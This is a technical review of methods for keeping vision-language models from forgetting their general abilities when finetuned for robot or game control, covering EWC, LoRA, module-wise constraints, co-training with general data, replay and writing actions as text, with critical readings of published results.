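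van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, measured how much these shortcuts cost. An image classifier learned five pairs of classes in sequence, and van de Ven repeated each experiment 30 times. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, 83.8% with sampled answers and 84.9% with the exact calculation. The exact calculation on only 500 images reached 84.6%. Having some estimate of importance mattered far more than having the best one.

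The estimates differ greatly in scale, however. On a simpler digit task, the best $\lambda$ for one common implementation was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact calculation. That implementation sums the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so gradients of 2 and −2 cancel. It performed about as well as the ordinary empirical Fisher once van de Ven tuned $\lambda$ for it. A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from another paper without copying its Fisher code may end up with almost no protection or a model that can't learn.

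The diagonal estimate also treats weights as independent. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, each with a Fisher value of 4. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 doesn't change the output, so the penalty should be zero, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the diagonal penalty is 0.04. Raising both by 0.1 does change the output, and the full matrix would give a penalty of 0.08, but the diagonal penalty is still 0.04. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) reports considerable gains in accuracy from including some of the interactions between weights, especially over long sequences of datasets.

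EWC makes two other assumptions that fit language models poorly. It assumes the base model is at a minimum of the pretraining loss, but pretraining usually stops while the loss is still falling, so the model isn't quite at one. It also assumes the weights stay near $\theta^*$, where its quadratic approximation holds, but learning to output robot actions can require large changes.

I'd expect the choice of old data to matter most, though.

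Fisher values computed from a sample of text protect the weights that help predict text, but may do little to protect the weights needed to describe images. Many developers also keep their pretraining data private, so anyone finetuning their models has to guess at a substitute.

### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA limits the form of the changes and needs no old data. It freezes each original weight matrix $W^*$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

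$$W = W^* + BA$$

If $W^*$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ has $m$ rows and $k$ columns, and $A$ has $k$ rows and $n$ columns. The number $k$ is the rank. Xiang and colleagues used a rank of 8. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the counts are

$$4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}777{,}216 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$$

LoRA therefore trains 0.4% as many numbers as full finetuning of that matrix. It can still change all 16.8 million entries of $W$, but only in coordinated patterns. At rank 1, for example, with $B = (1, 2)^\top$ and $A = (0.1, 0.3)$, the update is

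$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is always a multiple of the first, whatever the values of $A$ and $B$. This leaves fewer ways to fit accidental details of the new data or disturb old abilities. But LoRA doesn't limit the size of the update. Multiplying $B$ by 100 makes the update 100 times as large without changing its rank, so a long or aggressive training run can still do serious damage.

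### Penalising a low-rank update

Xiang and colleagues combined the two methods by applying the EWC penalty to the entries of the LoRA update. Since $W - W^* = BA$, each entry $h_i$ of $BA$ is exactly the distance that one weight has moved, and the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,h_i^2$$

This method, called EWC-LoRA, trains only $A$ and $B$, but its penalty depends on the full-size update. Suppose that in the two-by-two example only the top-left weight matters to the old task. A rank-1 update can leave that weight unchanged only by leaving its whole row or its whole column unchanged. At a higher rank, training can keep an important weight fixed and still change other weights in both its row and its column.

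The main practical benefit of EWC-LoRA is lower memory use. Ordinary EWC stores three arrays the size of the model: the weights in training, a frozen copy of the original weights and a Fisher value for each weight. For the six billion weights of GPT-J, at two bytes per number, each array takes about 12 GB. EWC-LoRA doesn't need to store the trained weights separately, because they can be computed from $W^*$, $B$ and $A$. It also reduces the optimiser's memory use, because it trains fewer numbers and AdamW, which Xiang and colleagues used, keeps two running averages for each one.

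EWC-LoRA still needs memory for about two full-size arrays, the frozen weights and the Fisher values. Xiang and colleagues reduced the memory further by storing the model weights in eight bits. Computing the Fisher values beforehand also requires gradients for the whole model on a sample of old data.

### What protected GPT-Neo

The main test of retained ability was perplexity on 5,000 samples from the Pile, the public text collection used to pretrain GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Household training raised GPT-Neo's perplexity by 0.875 with EWC alone, 0.240 with LoRA alone and 0.073 with both.

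Most of the protection came from LoRA. Adding it to EWC removed about 92% of the perplexity increase seen with EWC alone. The EWC penalty is still useful, since adding it to LoRA removed about 70% of the increase seen with LoRA alone. Xiang and colleagues don't report GPT-Neo's perplexity after unprotected finetuning, so the total damage that either method prevented is unknown.

The comparison may be unfair to EWC, because it shows each method at a single setting. A larger $\lambda$ would presumably have lowered the EWC version's perplexity but also its household skill. That version could have lost some skill and still counted better than EWC-LoRA, since it was almost twice as accurate. LoRA alone counted no better than EWC-LoRA, so the low rank seems to have limited counting accuracy, rather than the penalty. GPT-J did not have this problem and reached 63.92% with LoRA alone. A fair test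 would vary $\lambda$ and the rank and compare the methods at equal skill.

LoRA with a KL penalty did worst, with a perplexity of 5.029. This is strange, because a penalty for departing from the base model's outputs should not leave the model further from them than LoRA alone. The published formula is

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\theta^*}}\left[-\log\frac{P_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}{P_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

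which is the KL divergence with its sign reversed. Adding it to a loss would reward the model for moving away from the base model. It may be a misprint, like the missing minus sign in the paper's finetuning loss, but the perplexity moved in the direction that such an error in the code would produce. The result is therefore poor evidence against KL penalties in general.

The table compares all four models. Xiang and colleagues did not run EWC alone or the KL penalty on GPT-J, because of the memory and time required. They tested the two 13-billion-parameter models only with EWC-LoRA.

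| Model | Base | LoRA | EWC-LoRA | Increase with EWC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 4.120 | 4.360 | 4.193 | 1.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 3.443 | 3.675 | 3.537 | 2.7% |
| OPT 13B | 4.077 | not tested | 4.358 | 6.9% |
| LLaMA 13B | 3.036 | not tested | 3.069 | 1.1% |

Xiang and colleagues call the increases negligible, which is reasonable for three of the models but not for OPT-13B. Its perplexity rose by a larger percentage than GPT-Neo's did with LoRA alone. Size can't explain OPT-13B's larger increase, since LLaMA-13B is equally large and had the smallest one. Xiang and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they list $\lambda$ only for GPT-Neo and GPT-J.

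Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can still answer questions, so Xiang and colleagues also tested GPT-J on six language-understanding tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark. They conclude that the trained model matches or beats the base model, but the base model was so weak on these tasks that it had little ability to lose.

| SuperGLUE test | Base GPT-J | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 45.20 | 50 |
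| CB (whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or neither) | 41.07 | 33 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 47.29 | 50 |
| AX-g (implication, with gendered pronouns) | 50.00 | 50 |
| AX-b (implication, with varied grammar) | 57.50 | 50 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 59.00 | 50 |

On three of the six tests, base GPT-J did no better than guessing, so those scores would hardly have changed even if finetuning had completely destroyed its reading ability. The trained model scored 53.37 on AX-g, which is 12 more correct answers out of 356 than expected from guessing and could easily be chance. Tests on which the base model scores well above chance would have been much more informative.

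### A second version of EWC-LoRA

*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the combination for models that keep learning new tasks. Its version, also called EWC-LoRA, trains a fresh $A$ and $B$ for each task, with a penalty on the entries of their product. After each task, it adds the product to the model's weights and estimates the Fisher values on that task. It then multiplies the running total of Fisher values by 0.9 and adds the new ones. The next task starts from the new weights and the updated total.

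They measured two quantities that EWC has to balance. Stability is the share of its best performance that a model keeps on earlier tasks. Plasticity is how well it learns each new task compared with a model trained on that task alone. Write $a_{t,i}$ for the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. Let $b_i$ be the best accuracy on task $i$ at any stage before the last, and $a_i^{\text{ref}}$ the accuracy of the model trained only on task $i$. Then

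$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\frac{a_{T,i}}{b_i}, \qquad \text{plasticity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{a_{i,i}}{a_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

Suppose a model learns two tasks in turn. It reaches 90% on the first, the same as its reference, and drops to 81% after learning the second, so its stability is 81/90, or 90%. It reaches 76% on the second task, where the reference reaches 80%, so its plasticity is the average of 100% (90/90) and 95% (76/80), or 97.5%.

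The main comparison used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An image model pretrained on a much larger collection learned the classes in ten groups of ten. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

| Penalty | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LoRA only) | 82.99 | 87.56 | 98.86 |
| Fisher values computed once, in advance | 83.87 | 93.15 | 94.74 |
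| Separate penalties on $A$ and $B$ | 86.41 | 94.23 | 96.47 |
| Penalty on $BA$, updated after each task | 87.91 | 94.45 | 97.99 |

Separate penalties do worse because the model's behaviour depends on the product of $A$ and $B$. If both were single numbers, the pairs (2, 0.05) and (0.1, 1) would change the model identically, because both multiply to 0.1. But a penalty that adds the squares of the two numbers would be about 4.0 for the first pair and 1.01 for the second. Separate penalties therefore restrict changes that make no difference to the model, which fits the lower plasticity in the table.

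The low score for Fisher values computed in advance seems to count against the approach Xiang and colleagues used. Zheng and colleagues argue that such values include directions belonging to the frozen weights, which add noise. This is hard to reconcile with their own proof that gradients with respect to the full weights and to the update are identical. The low score probably has more to do with when they computed the values and what data they used.

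They computed the advance values from the images in all ten upcoming tasks, whereas Xiang and colleagues aimed to protect pretraining. A penalty based on future tasks tends to hold in place the weights that those tasks need to change. The computed values also added little here, since giving every weight the same importance produced almost the same results, with a stability of 92.26 and a plasticity of 94.63. The experiment shows that a fixed Fisher estimate is a poor choice for a long series of tasks, but it provides little evidence about a single round of household training with Fisher values from pretraining text.

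Zheng and colleagues' results support Xiang and colleagues' view that a low rank by itself protects old abilities. When they lowered the rank of plain LoRA from 16 to 1, stability on CIFAR-100 rose from 86.25 to 89.95, and plasticity fell from 100.42 to 97.36. (Plasticity can exceed 100 because the reference model had a rank of 10.) On ImageNet-R, a harder set of drawings, sculptures and other renderings, the same change raised stability by almost eight points and lowered plasticity by almost five.

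Their full method beat plain LoRA on all four image benchmarks, by 3.7 to 19.9 points in final accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it raised memory use from about 18 GB to 24 GB and added nine seconds to each ten-minute task. They also tried it on two small language models that learned to classify news, reviews and other texts in sequence. On T5-large it averaged 76.39%, compared with 75.01% for a competing LoRA method. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model it averaged 63.08%, compared with 60.30% for the best competitor.

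These results apply only partly to embodied training. The tasks in each sequence all output class labels, while a VLM that becomes a robot controller has to produce a new type of output. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that their digit networks reused the layers near the output, probably because the labels stayed the same when the pixels changed. A robot's backbone has less opportunity for such reuse.

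Old tasks are also much more clearly defined in image classification. Zheng and colleagues could estimate Fisher values from the full training data of every earlier task and then test the model on exactly those tasks, but no dataset covers all of a language model's general ability. Their stability score also doesn't measure the loss of abilities the image model had before the first task, which is the kind of loss that matters most in embodied finetuning.

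In the closest robot experiments, pretrained VLAs learned LIBERO tasks one after another without replaying old data. Forgetting was severe, and EWC barely reduced it. The experiments measured how well the models retained earlier robot skills, so they don't rule out a benefit for language, but they show that a method that works on image classes may not work on robot tasks.

### Different limits for different modules

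Huang and colleagues designed MAPS (Module-Wise Proximity Scheduling) for VLAs. It protects each module as a whole, with a strength that depends on the module's position in the model, and needs neither Fisher values nor old data. They worked with VLAs that use two image encoders, DINOv2, which is good at depth and shape, and SigLIP, which links images to words. A language model takes the encoders' outputs, and an action module produces the movements.

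To find out which parts need protection, they first trained a small VLA called MiniVLA-OFT with different parts frozen. In SimplerEnv, freezing only DINOv2 raised success from 13.5% to 30.5% on familiar tasks and from 8.9% to 33.6% on tasks with new surroundings or objects. Freezing only the early language layers reduced success on familiar tasks to zero. On LIBERO, with a different VLA, freezing the early language layers raised success from 83% to 91%. Which parts to freeze therefore depends on the model and the tasks.

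MAPS replaces freezing with a pull towards the pretrained weights that weakens from one module to the next. With $K$ modules in order from DINOv2 to the last part of the language model, module $k$ gets the strength

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{K-1}\right)$$

With five modules and $\lambda_{\max} = 0.5$, the strengths would be 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. The action module gets no pull because it starts from random weights and has no earlier state to preserve.

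The pull acts after each training step. Write $\tilde\theta$ for a module's weights after the ordinary update, $\theta_0$ for its pretrained weights, and $d_{\text{before}}$ and $d_{\text{after}}$ for its distance from $\theta_0$ before and after that update. MAPS sets the weights to

$$\theta = \tilde\theta - \lambda_k\, r\,(\tilde\theta - \theta_0), \qquad r = \frac{\max(0,\; d_{\text{after}} - d_{\text{before}})}{d_{\text{after}}}$$

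If an update increases the distance from 1 to 1.25, $r$ is 0.2. With $\lambda_k = 0.5$, the pull removes 10% of the distance, leaving 1.125. With $\lambda_k = 1$, it would restore the old distance of 1. MAPS applies the correction only when the current gradient on the robot data points back towards the pretrained weights, so the correction doesn't work directly against the new task. The distance can still grow at such a step, partly because the optimiser carries momentum from earlier steps.

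The table gives average success rates in SimplerEnv for three VLAs, with and without MAPS.

| Model | Familiar tasks, ordinary | Familiar tasks, MAPS | New conditions, ordinary | New conditions, MAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA-OFT | 13.5 | 30.0 | 8.9 | 35.8 |
| MiniVLA-VQ | 44.0 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 34.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0 | 23.0 | 8.7 | 17.1 |

MAPS helped most where ordinary finetuning had done worst. With MiniVLA-OFT, constraining every module equally reached 13.6% under new conditions. MAPS did far better than that, but only slightly better than freezing DINOv2 and training everything else. Huang and colleagues argue that a soft constraint avoids the uneven results of freezing. However, they used values of $\lambda_{\max}$ from 0.5 to 3.2 for different models and benchmarks, so MAPS still has to be tuned.

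In the LIBERO experiments, four VLAs were trained on 90 tasks and tested on four suites of other tasks. MAPS improved the average on the new suites for all four models, but the best result was only 7%. Keeping a model close to its pretrained weights was not enough to make it generalise to new tasks.

Results on a real arm were better. After training on 600 demonstrations, MiniVLA-OFT succeeded in 40% of trials on four familiar tasks, such as stacking cups and closing a laptop, and MAPS raised this to 72.5%. On variants with different objects or positions, MAPS succeeded in 52.5% of trials. Huang and colleagues report 22.5% for ordinary finetuning, but the four scores they list average 25%, so the improvement is 27.5 points rather than the 30 they report. This comparison used 40 trials per method.

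These tests all measure robot control, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether their models could still answer questions or describe images. MAPS may do little for language, because it protects the image encoders most and lets the last language layers change freely. A natural next experiment would be to add a Fisher penalty to the language layers, but this might worsen robot control, since the freezing experiments suggest that those layers have to change most for the model to act.

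## Mixing general data into embodied training

EWC protects old abilities with an approximation of the loss on old data. Co-training computes a loss of that kind directly, by putting general examples, such as web text or questions about pictures, into the same training run as the embodied data. If $p$ is the share of general examples and $\lambda$ is an optional weight on their loss, the training loss is

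$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{embodied}} + p\,\lambda\,L_{\text{general}}$$

In the earlier example of a model with two weights, a step on robot data alone lowered the robot loss by 0.13 and raised the general loss by 0.01. With one general example for every five robot examples and $\lambda = 1$, the robot and general gradients combine to

$$\tfrac{5}{6}(3, 2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1, -2) \approx (2.67,\ 1.33)$$

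The same step now leaves the general loss unchanged and still lowers the robot loss by 0.107. With equal shares, the general loss falls by 0.02, but the robot loss falls by only 0.06. A real base model starts much closer to a minimum of its general loss, so its general gradient is small at first and grows as the robot data moves the weights away from that minimum.

RT-2, the model that gave VLAs their name, popularized this approach in robotics in 2023. Its developers, who called the method co-finetuning, kept training on web images and text while adding robot demonstrations, mainly to help the robot handle unfamiliar objects and scenes.

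### Choosing the ratio

The share $p$ controls how often the model sees general examples, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly each one affects the model's parameters, so a published mixing ratio is hard to interpret without the loss weights. The robot model in *Rho* (2026) uses both $p$ and $\lambda$. Nine in ten of its updates use robot data. The rest use pointing tasks or questions about images, and the developers multiply their loss by 0.02. The language loss therefore has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, compared with 0.9 for the robot loss. The real imbalance may be much smaller, because the language loss measures errors in words and the robot loss measures errors in movements.

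Developers mix in very different proportions of image-and-text data. It makes up half of each batch in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025), a third in *RoboSemanticBench* (2026), and only 8.5% of the pretraining mixture in *Qwen-VLA* (2026). Less than half of that 8.5% is general material. The rest is questions about driving, exercises in locating objects, and captions of robot actions.

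*Actions as Language* objects that finding a good ratio takes many training runs and real-world tests, because developers have to check both question answering and robot control. Yu and colleagues report that finetuning one of their models takes up to a day on 16 high-end GPUs, and that their real-robot evaluation has 90 trials per model. As a rough estimate from these figures, trying five ratios with three loss weights each would take up to 15 days of training and 1,350 robot trials.

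### How SIMA 2 learned to play

The best-known recent example of co-training is *SIMA 2* (2025), an agent that follows instructions in 3D video games. Google DeepMind built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster models. The agent sees only the screen and plays using a keyboard and mouse. It writes its key presses and mouse movements as structured text, which software converts into commands, and it can also write out its reasoning or talk to the user.

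Supervised finetuning used gameplay data and Gemini pretraining data. Most of the gameplay came from people. Some players recorded themselves and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, one giving live instructions and the other carrying them out, so that each instruction came before the action. The developers cut the recordings into short pieces with one instruction each.

These recordings contain no written reasoning, so the developers also made "bridge data" by having Gemini Pro, a larger model, add reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good episodes. The added text had to fit the screen and the actions. Without such examples, a model might keep its language ability and learn to play, but never use language to guide its actions. The finished agent can do this. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the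 red house and walked there.

The Gemini pretraining data contained no gameplay. The developers call the mixture "crucial" for keeping the base model's vision, dialogue and reasoning.

Reinforcement learning came next. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked for success. The developers also included questions about screenshots and rewarded correct answers, so the agent got some practice answering questions as well as playing.

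SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human players. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even though the developers worked hard on the prompts. They conclude that competent embodied behaviour does not emerge from pretraining on language and images. GPT-6 Astra's later results on robot tasks show that this conclusion is too broad, but SIMA 2 clearly learned most of what it needed for these games from finetuning.

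### What SIMA 2 lost

The developers compared the agent with base Gemini on three tests of general ability. Each figure is a change relative to the base model's score.

| Test | After supervised finetuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

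The developers call these losses minor, which is reasonable compared with OpenVLA's zero on every general test. But losing a quarter of its score in mathematics or a fifth in science isn't minor for someone who wants to use the model as an assistant. The developers do not give the base scores. If base Gemini scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, for example, the final agent would score 52.3%. Guessing gives 25%, so the agent's margin over guessing would fall by almost a third, from 40 points to 27.3.

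The developers also say that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss, but the loss in programming doubled and the loss in science grew, while mathematics recovered. The recovery could be partly chance, because an AIME contest has only 15 problems and the developers give no margin of error. The initial drop may have been large because these problems need long chains of reasoning. Models learn much of that skill after pretraining, but the general data in the mixture came from pretraining.

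The bigger problem is that the developers do not report results for a version trained without the general data, so their table cannot show how much of the surviving ability is due to the mixture. Writing actions as text may have helped, as may the bridge data. The developers also do not state the mixing ratio. The mixture was supposed to protect vision and dialogue too, but the evidence for those consists mostly of examples.

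SIMA 2 can also improve by practicing. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not trained on, a Gemini model scored the agent's attempts at a fixed set of tasks, and the agent then trained on those attempts. It passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks at first and eventually passed all of them. The developers did not repeat the three general tests after this training.

### A mixture that failed

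Yu and colleagues got a much worse result from a mixture that was half general data. They finetuned two Qwen vision-language models, with three and four billion parameters, on robot data and questions about images. Scores on four tests of image understanding fell steeply as training went on. They show the scores from this co-training only in a chart. The near-zero POPE score came from training on robot data alone. They write that co-training "merely mitigates the symptoms", so the general data seems to have helped somewhat.

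The result is surprising because half the examples gave the models practice at what the tests measure. Even a model that had forgotten a lot should have learned to answer "yes" or "no". *StarVLA* (2026), which documents the software that Yu and colleagues used, recommends co-training for this problem. It warns that a model trained only on actions can forget within thousands of steps, and claims that image-and-text data counteracts this.

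The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | SIMA 2 | Yu and colleagues' co-training test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemini Flash-Lite, size not stated | Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion parameters |
| Actions | Structured text | Continuous movements in their standard VLA |
| General data | Gemini pretraining data | Questions about images |
| Share of general data | Not stated | 50% |
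| Tests of general ability | Programming, mathematics, science | Image understanding |

### Whether the share was too small

Experiments on text models make it unlikely that Yu and colleagues used too little general data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, 2025) trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then finetuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal documents and program code. Pretraining data made up 0% to 5% of the finetuning mix, and as little as 1% prevented most of the forgetting.

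They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and found that a simple formula predicts it well:

$$\text{rise in loss} = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of finetuning tokens, and the other letters except $p$ are constants fitted to each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with the size of the model. Replaying a share $p$ of old data has the same effect in the formula as making the model $1 + Bp$ times larger.

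For program code, $B$ is 1,512, so mixing in 1% old data counts as a 16-fold increase in model size. With their constants, finetuning a 109-million-parameter model on 30 million tokens of code alone raises the loss by about 0.36 and perplexity by 44%. With 1% old data, the loss rises by 0.11 and perplexity by 11%. With 5%, perplexity still rises by about 7%, so most of the benefit comes from the first 1%.

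Replay also helps more when the new data is less like the pretraining data. $B$ is 287 for Wikipedia articles but 9,135 for a collection of mathematics problems. This pattern may not extend to VLAs, although robot data is even less like web text. Bethune and colleagues' models only predicted text, and each score comes from the point at which the model did best on unseen finetuning text. In one case that was after 1,800 steps, when the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of old data. Yu and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps by default, and robot developers don't usually stop early to protect language ability.

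The replayed data also has to be varied. When Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of old text during longer runs, the model trained on the same passages many times, began to memorise them and forgot more of the rest.

### Whether it was the wrong data

The SIMA team could mix in data from Gemini's own pretraining. Outside developers usually need a substitute, which can do harm.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, finetuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's pretraining data isn't public, so they replayed text from the training set of another open model, OLMo 3. With the usual next-token loss, the model forgot more with this replay than with none. They suggest that the model was learning a second new kind of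 text as well as Verilog.

A KL penalty on the same substitute text almost eliminated the forgetting. Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "cup", 0.39 to "mug" and 0.01 to "glass", and the next word in the substitute text is "glass". Next-token loss trains the model to raise the probability of "glass", which changes what it learned in pretraining. The KL penalty only trains it to keep its old probabilities, whichever word comes next in the text.

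The model can also write its own replay data. Given nothing but the marker that opens a text, Llama produced passages that resembled pretraining data, such as the start of a clinical trial report or a computer program. For text $x$ sampled from the base model, the KL divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{base}}}\big[\log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

Training can't change the first term, and the second is the ordinary next-token loss. So on text the model wrote itself, the two methods change the weights in the same direction on average. Next-token loss is noisier because it counts each sampled word as the only right answer.

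In a separate experiment with a small text model, replay protected pretraining knowledge much better than LoRA did. LoRA learned less of the new material than ordinary finetuning and also forgot more. Xiang and colleagues found instead that LoRA gave most of the protection, so its value seems to depend on the model and the data.

Yu and colleagues trained on general visual questions but do not say whether these came from Qwen's own training data. A poor match with that data could explain part of their result, but it can't easily explain a collapse, because a model that learns a new style of question and answer should still be able to answer questions. ChatVLA also used substitutes for its base model's training data, as a smaller share of the mix, and kept most of the base model's scores, perhaps because it trained language and robot control in separate layers.

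### Model size and action format

Model size probably matters too. PaLM-E's largest version lost far less language ability than its smallest. Marek and colleagues offer an explanation, which is that a model can store only so much information, and a small model trained on a huge amount of text has little room left. They pretrained models with six million parameters on English and some Spanish, then finetuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty to protect their English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve only by forgetting English. Developers often train small models for a very long time so that they need less compute to run, so the backbones that suit robots may have the least spare capacity.

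The action format is another plausible cause. SIMA 2 writes its actions as text, which Gemini could already produce. Yu and colleagues' standard VLA adds a new action expert, whose early gradients can damage the backbone. General examples can repair some of that damage only if their loss has enough weight relative to the robot loss. Yu and colleagues do not state the loss weights for their mixture. If the language loss had a very low weight, a 50% share of general data would protect the backbone much less than that percentage suggests.

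The evidence suggests that the action format, the loss weights and the general data itself matter more than the mixing ratio, but not which of the three matters most. A useful experiment would be to finetune one Qwen model on the same robot data several times, changing only one of these factors each time. The tests would need to cover text as well as images, because the scores for SIMA 2 and the Qwen models measure different abilities.

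### Effects on the new skill

Mixing in general data leaves less training time for embodied examples, but in text models it often improves learning of the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that with replay, a small model learned as much from its finetuning data as it would have learned from up to 1.87 times as much data without replay. In eight-billion-parameter models, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Bethune and colleagues saw little effect on the new task at most settings, and some improvement when finetuning data was scarce.

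Robot results are also mostly positive. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compared several kinds of additional data while keeping the robot data and the total amount of pretraining fixed. Image captions improved robot performance most, but even text-only instructions helped. A mixture of all of them did slightly worse than captions alone, probably because it contained fewer captions.

In *UniWAM* (2026), adding questions about images to robot data improved success in one test setting and reduced it in another. The same questions helped in both settings when the training data also included videos filmed from a person's point of view, and average success rose to 71.73%.

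However, better robot control doesn't show that a model has kept its general ability, and the training schedule can put that ability at risk again. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) credits general image-and-text data with reducing forgetting, but by default the model trains on that data only in pretraining, not in the later training on specific robot tasks. If the robot data in that later stage changes weights that the model needs for language, there are no general examples to counteract the change.

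## Writing actions as ordinary text

Co-training leaves the robot data unchanged and adds general data to counteract its effects. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues present VLM2VLA, a method that rewrites recorded robot movements in words and numbers that a vision-language model already uses. They expected this data to be close enough to the pretraining data that a small LoRA update could teach the model to act without any general data. SIMA 2, by contrast, combined text actions with general data.

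### One movement in several formats

The robot data came from BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations in which people steer a small robot arm by remote control. In one demonstration, the arm reaches for a yellow pepper, and part of the reach moves the gripper 2 mm back, 4 mm to the right and 23 mm down, with its fingers open. A VLA could express this movement in several ways.

| Format | Output for this movement |
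|---|---|
| Discrete tokens | Four rarely used tokens, each standing for a small range of values |
| Continuous outputs | Four numbers that a separate action expert computes from the backbone's features |
| Integers as text | 480 460 270 1000 |
| Decimals as text | [-0.002, -0.004, -0.023, 1.0] |
| Words | Move down 2 cm |

The integers here assume a scale on which 0 means −5 cm and 1000 means 5 cm, with 1000 for an open gripper.

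*VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of discrete tokens. Fine control can require thousands of intervals, which take up vocabulary space needed for words, and a token that developers reuse for a movement may lose its old meaning. An action expert avoids both problems but adds a network whose weights start out random. Writing actions as text requires no new tokens or layers. Its main disadvantage is that the model has to generate several tokens for every number.

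### How VLM2VLA works

Each demonstration contains images, movements and a single instruction, so Hancock and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 add the missing language. They gave Gemini the whole recording and an explanation of the robot's axes. It divided the recording into steps and wrote a subtask and a motion plan for each, along with the matching movements. For "open the silver pot", it produced six subtasks, from moving to the lid's handle to retracting the arm. The motion plan for lifting the lid describes a mainly upward movement with the gripper closed. Labelling the whole dataset cost about $900.

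The recorded movements were too small to use directly. Reaching for the pepper took ten commands, most of them shorter than a centimetre, and a model trained on such commands often predicted hardly any movement even when its plan was sensible. Hancock and colleagues therefore merged neighbouring commands. The first three for the pepper, in metres forward, left and up, add up to the movement in the table:

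$$(0,\,0,\,0) + (-0.002,\,0,\,-0.007) + (0,\,-0.004,\,-0.016) = (-0.002,\,-0.004,\,-0.023)$$

Merging reduced the ten commands to four. The gripper moves down 2.3 cm, then 4.5 cm, then 0.6 cm, and closes on the pepper.

The finished model generates the same three kinds of text in order. Write $L$ for the instruction, $o_i$ for the camera image at step $i$, $l_i$ for the subtask, $m_i$ for the motion plan and $a_i$ for the list of commands. The probability of the whole output is

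$$p(a_i, m_i, l_i \mid o_i, L) = p(l_i \mid o_i, L)\; p(m_i \mid l_i, o_i)\; p(a_i \mid m_i, l_i, o_i)$$

If the model has a 90% chance of choosing the right subtask, then a 90% chance of planning it well, and then an 80% chance of writing good commands, it gets all three right about 65% of the time. Only the first step uses the instruction. A model that turns a Hindi instruction into "Move to Carrot" can therefore do the rest in English, but if it names the wrong object, the later steps can't correct the mistake because they don't use the instruction. In practice, VLM2VLA writes all the subtasks from the first image and keeps that list for the whole attempt.

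After the robot carries out each list of commands, a verifier (Gemini 2.5 Pro) compares the images from before and after, then decides whether the robot should repeat the subtask or go on to the next one. The verifier is prompted to treat a movement as a failure if the gripper ends up badly placed for the next grasp.

Hancock and colleagues finetuned Gemma-3-12B, an open vision-language model from Google with 12 billion parameters, using rank-16 LoRA on all its linear layers. One pass through the data took about 300 GPU-hours. They also added questions about the robot images, such as whether the arm had completed a subtask and which way it should move next.

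### Token probabilities before finetuning

To test whether text is closer to pretraining, Hancock and colleagues measured how probable robot commands were under Gemma before finetuning. They compared commands written as ordinary text with the same commands after replacing the digits 0 to 9 with the ten tokens Gemma was least likely to produce. The average log-probability was about −11 with the unlikely tokens and between −3 and 0 with ordinary digits. Even a gap of 8 makes ordinary text about $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$ times as probable per token, so finetuning has far less to change before the model will write commands at all.

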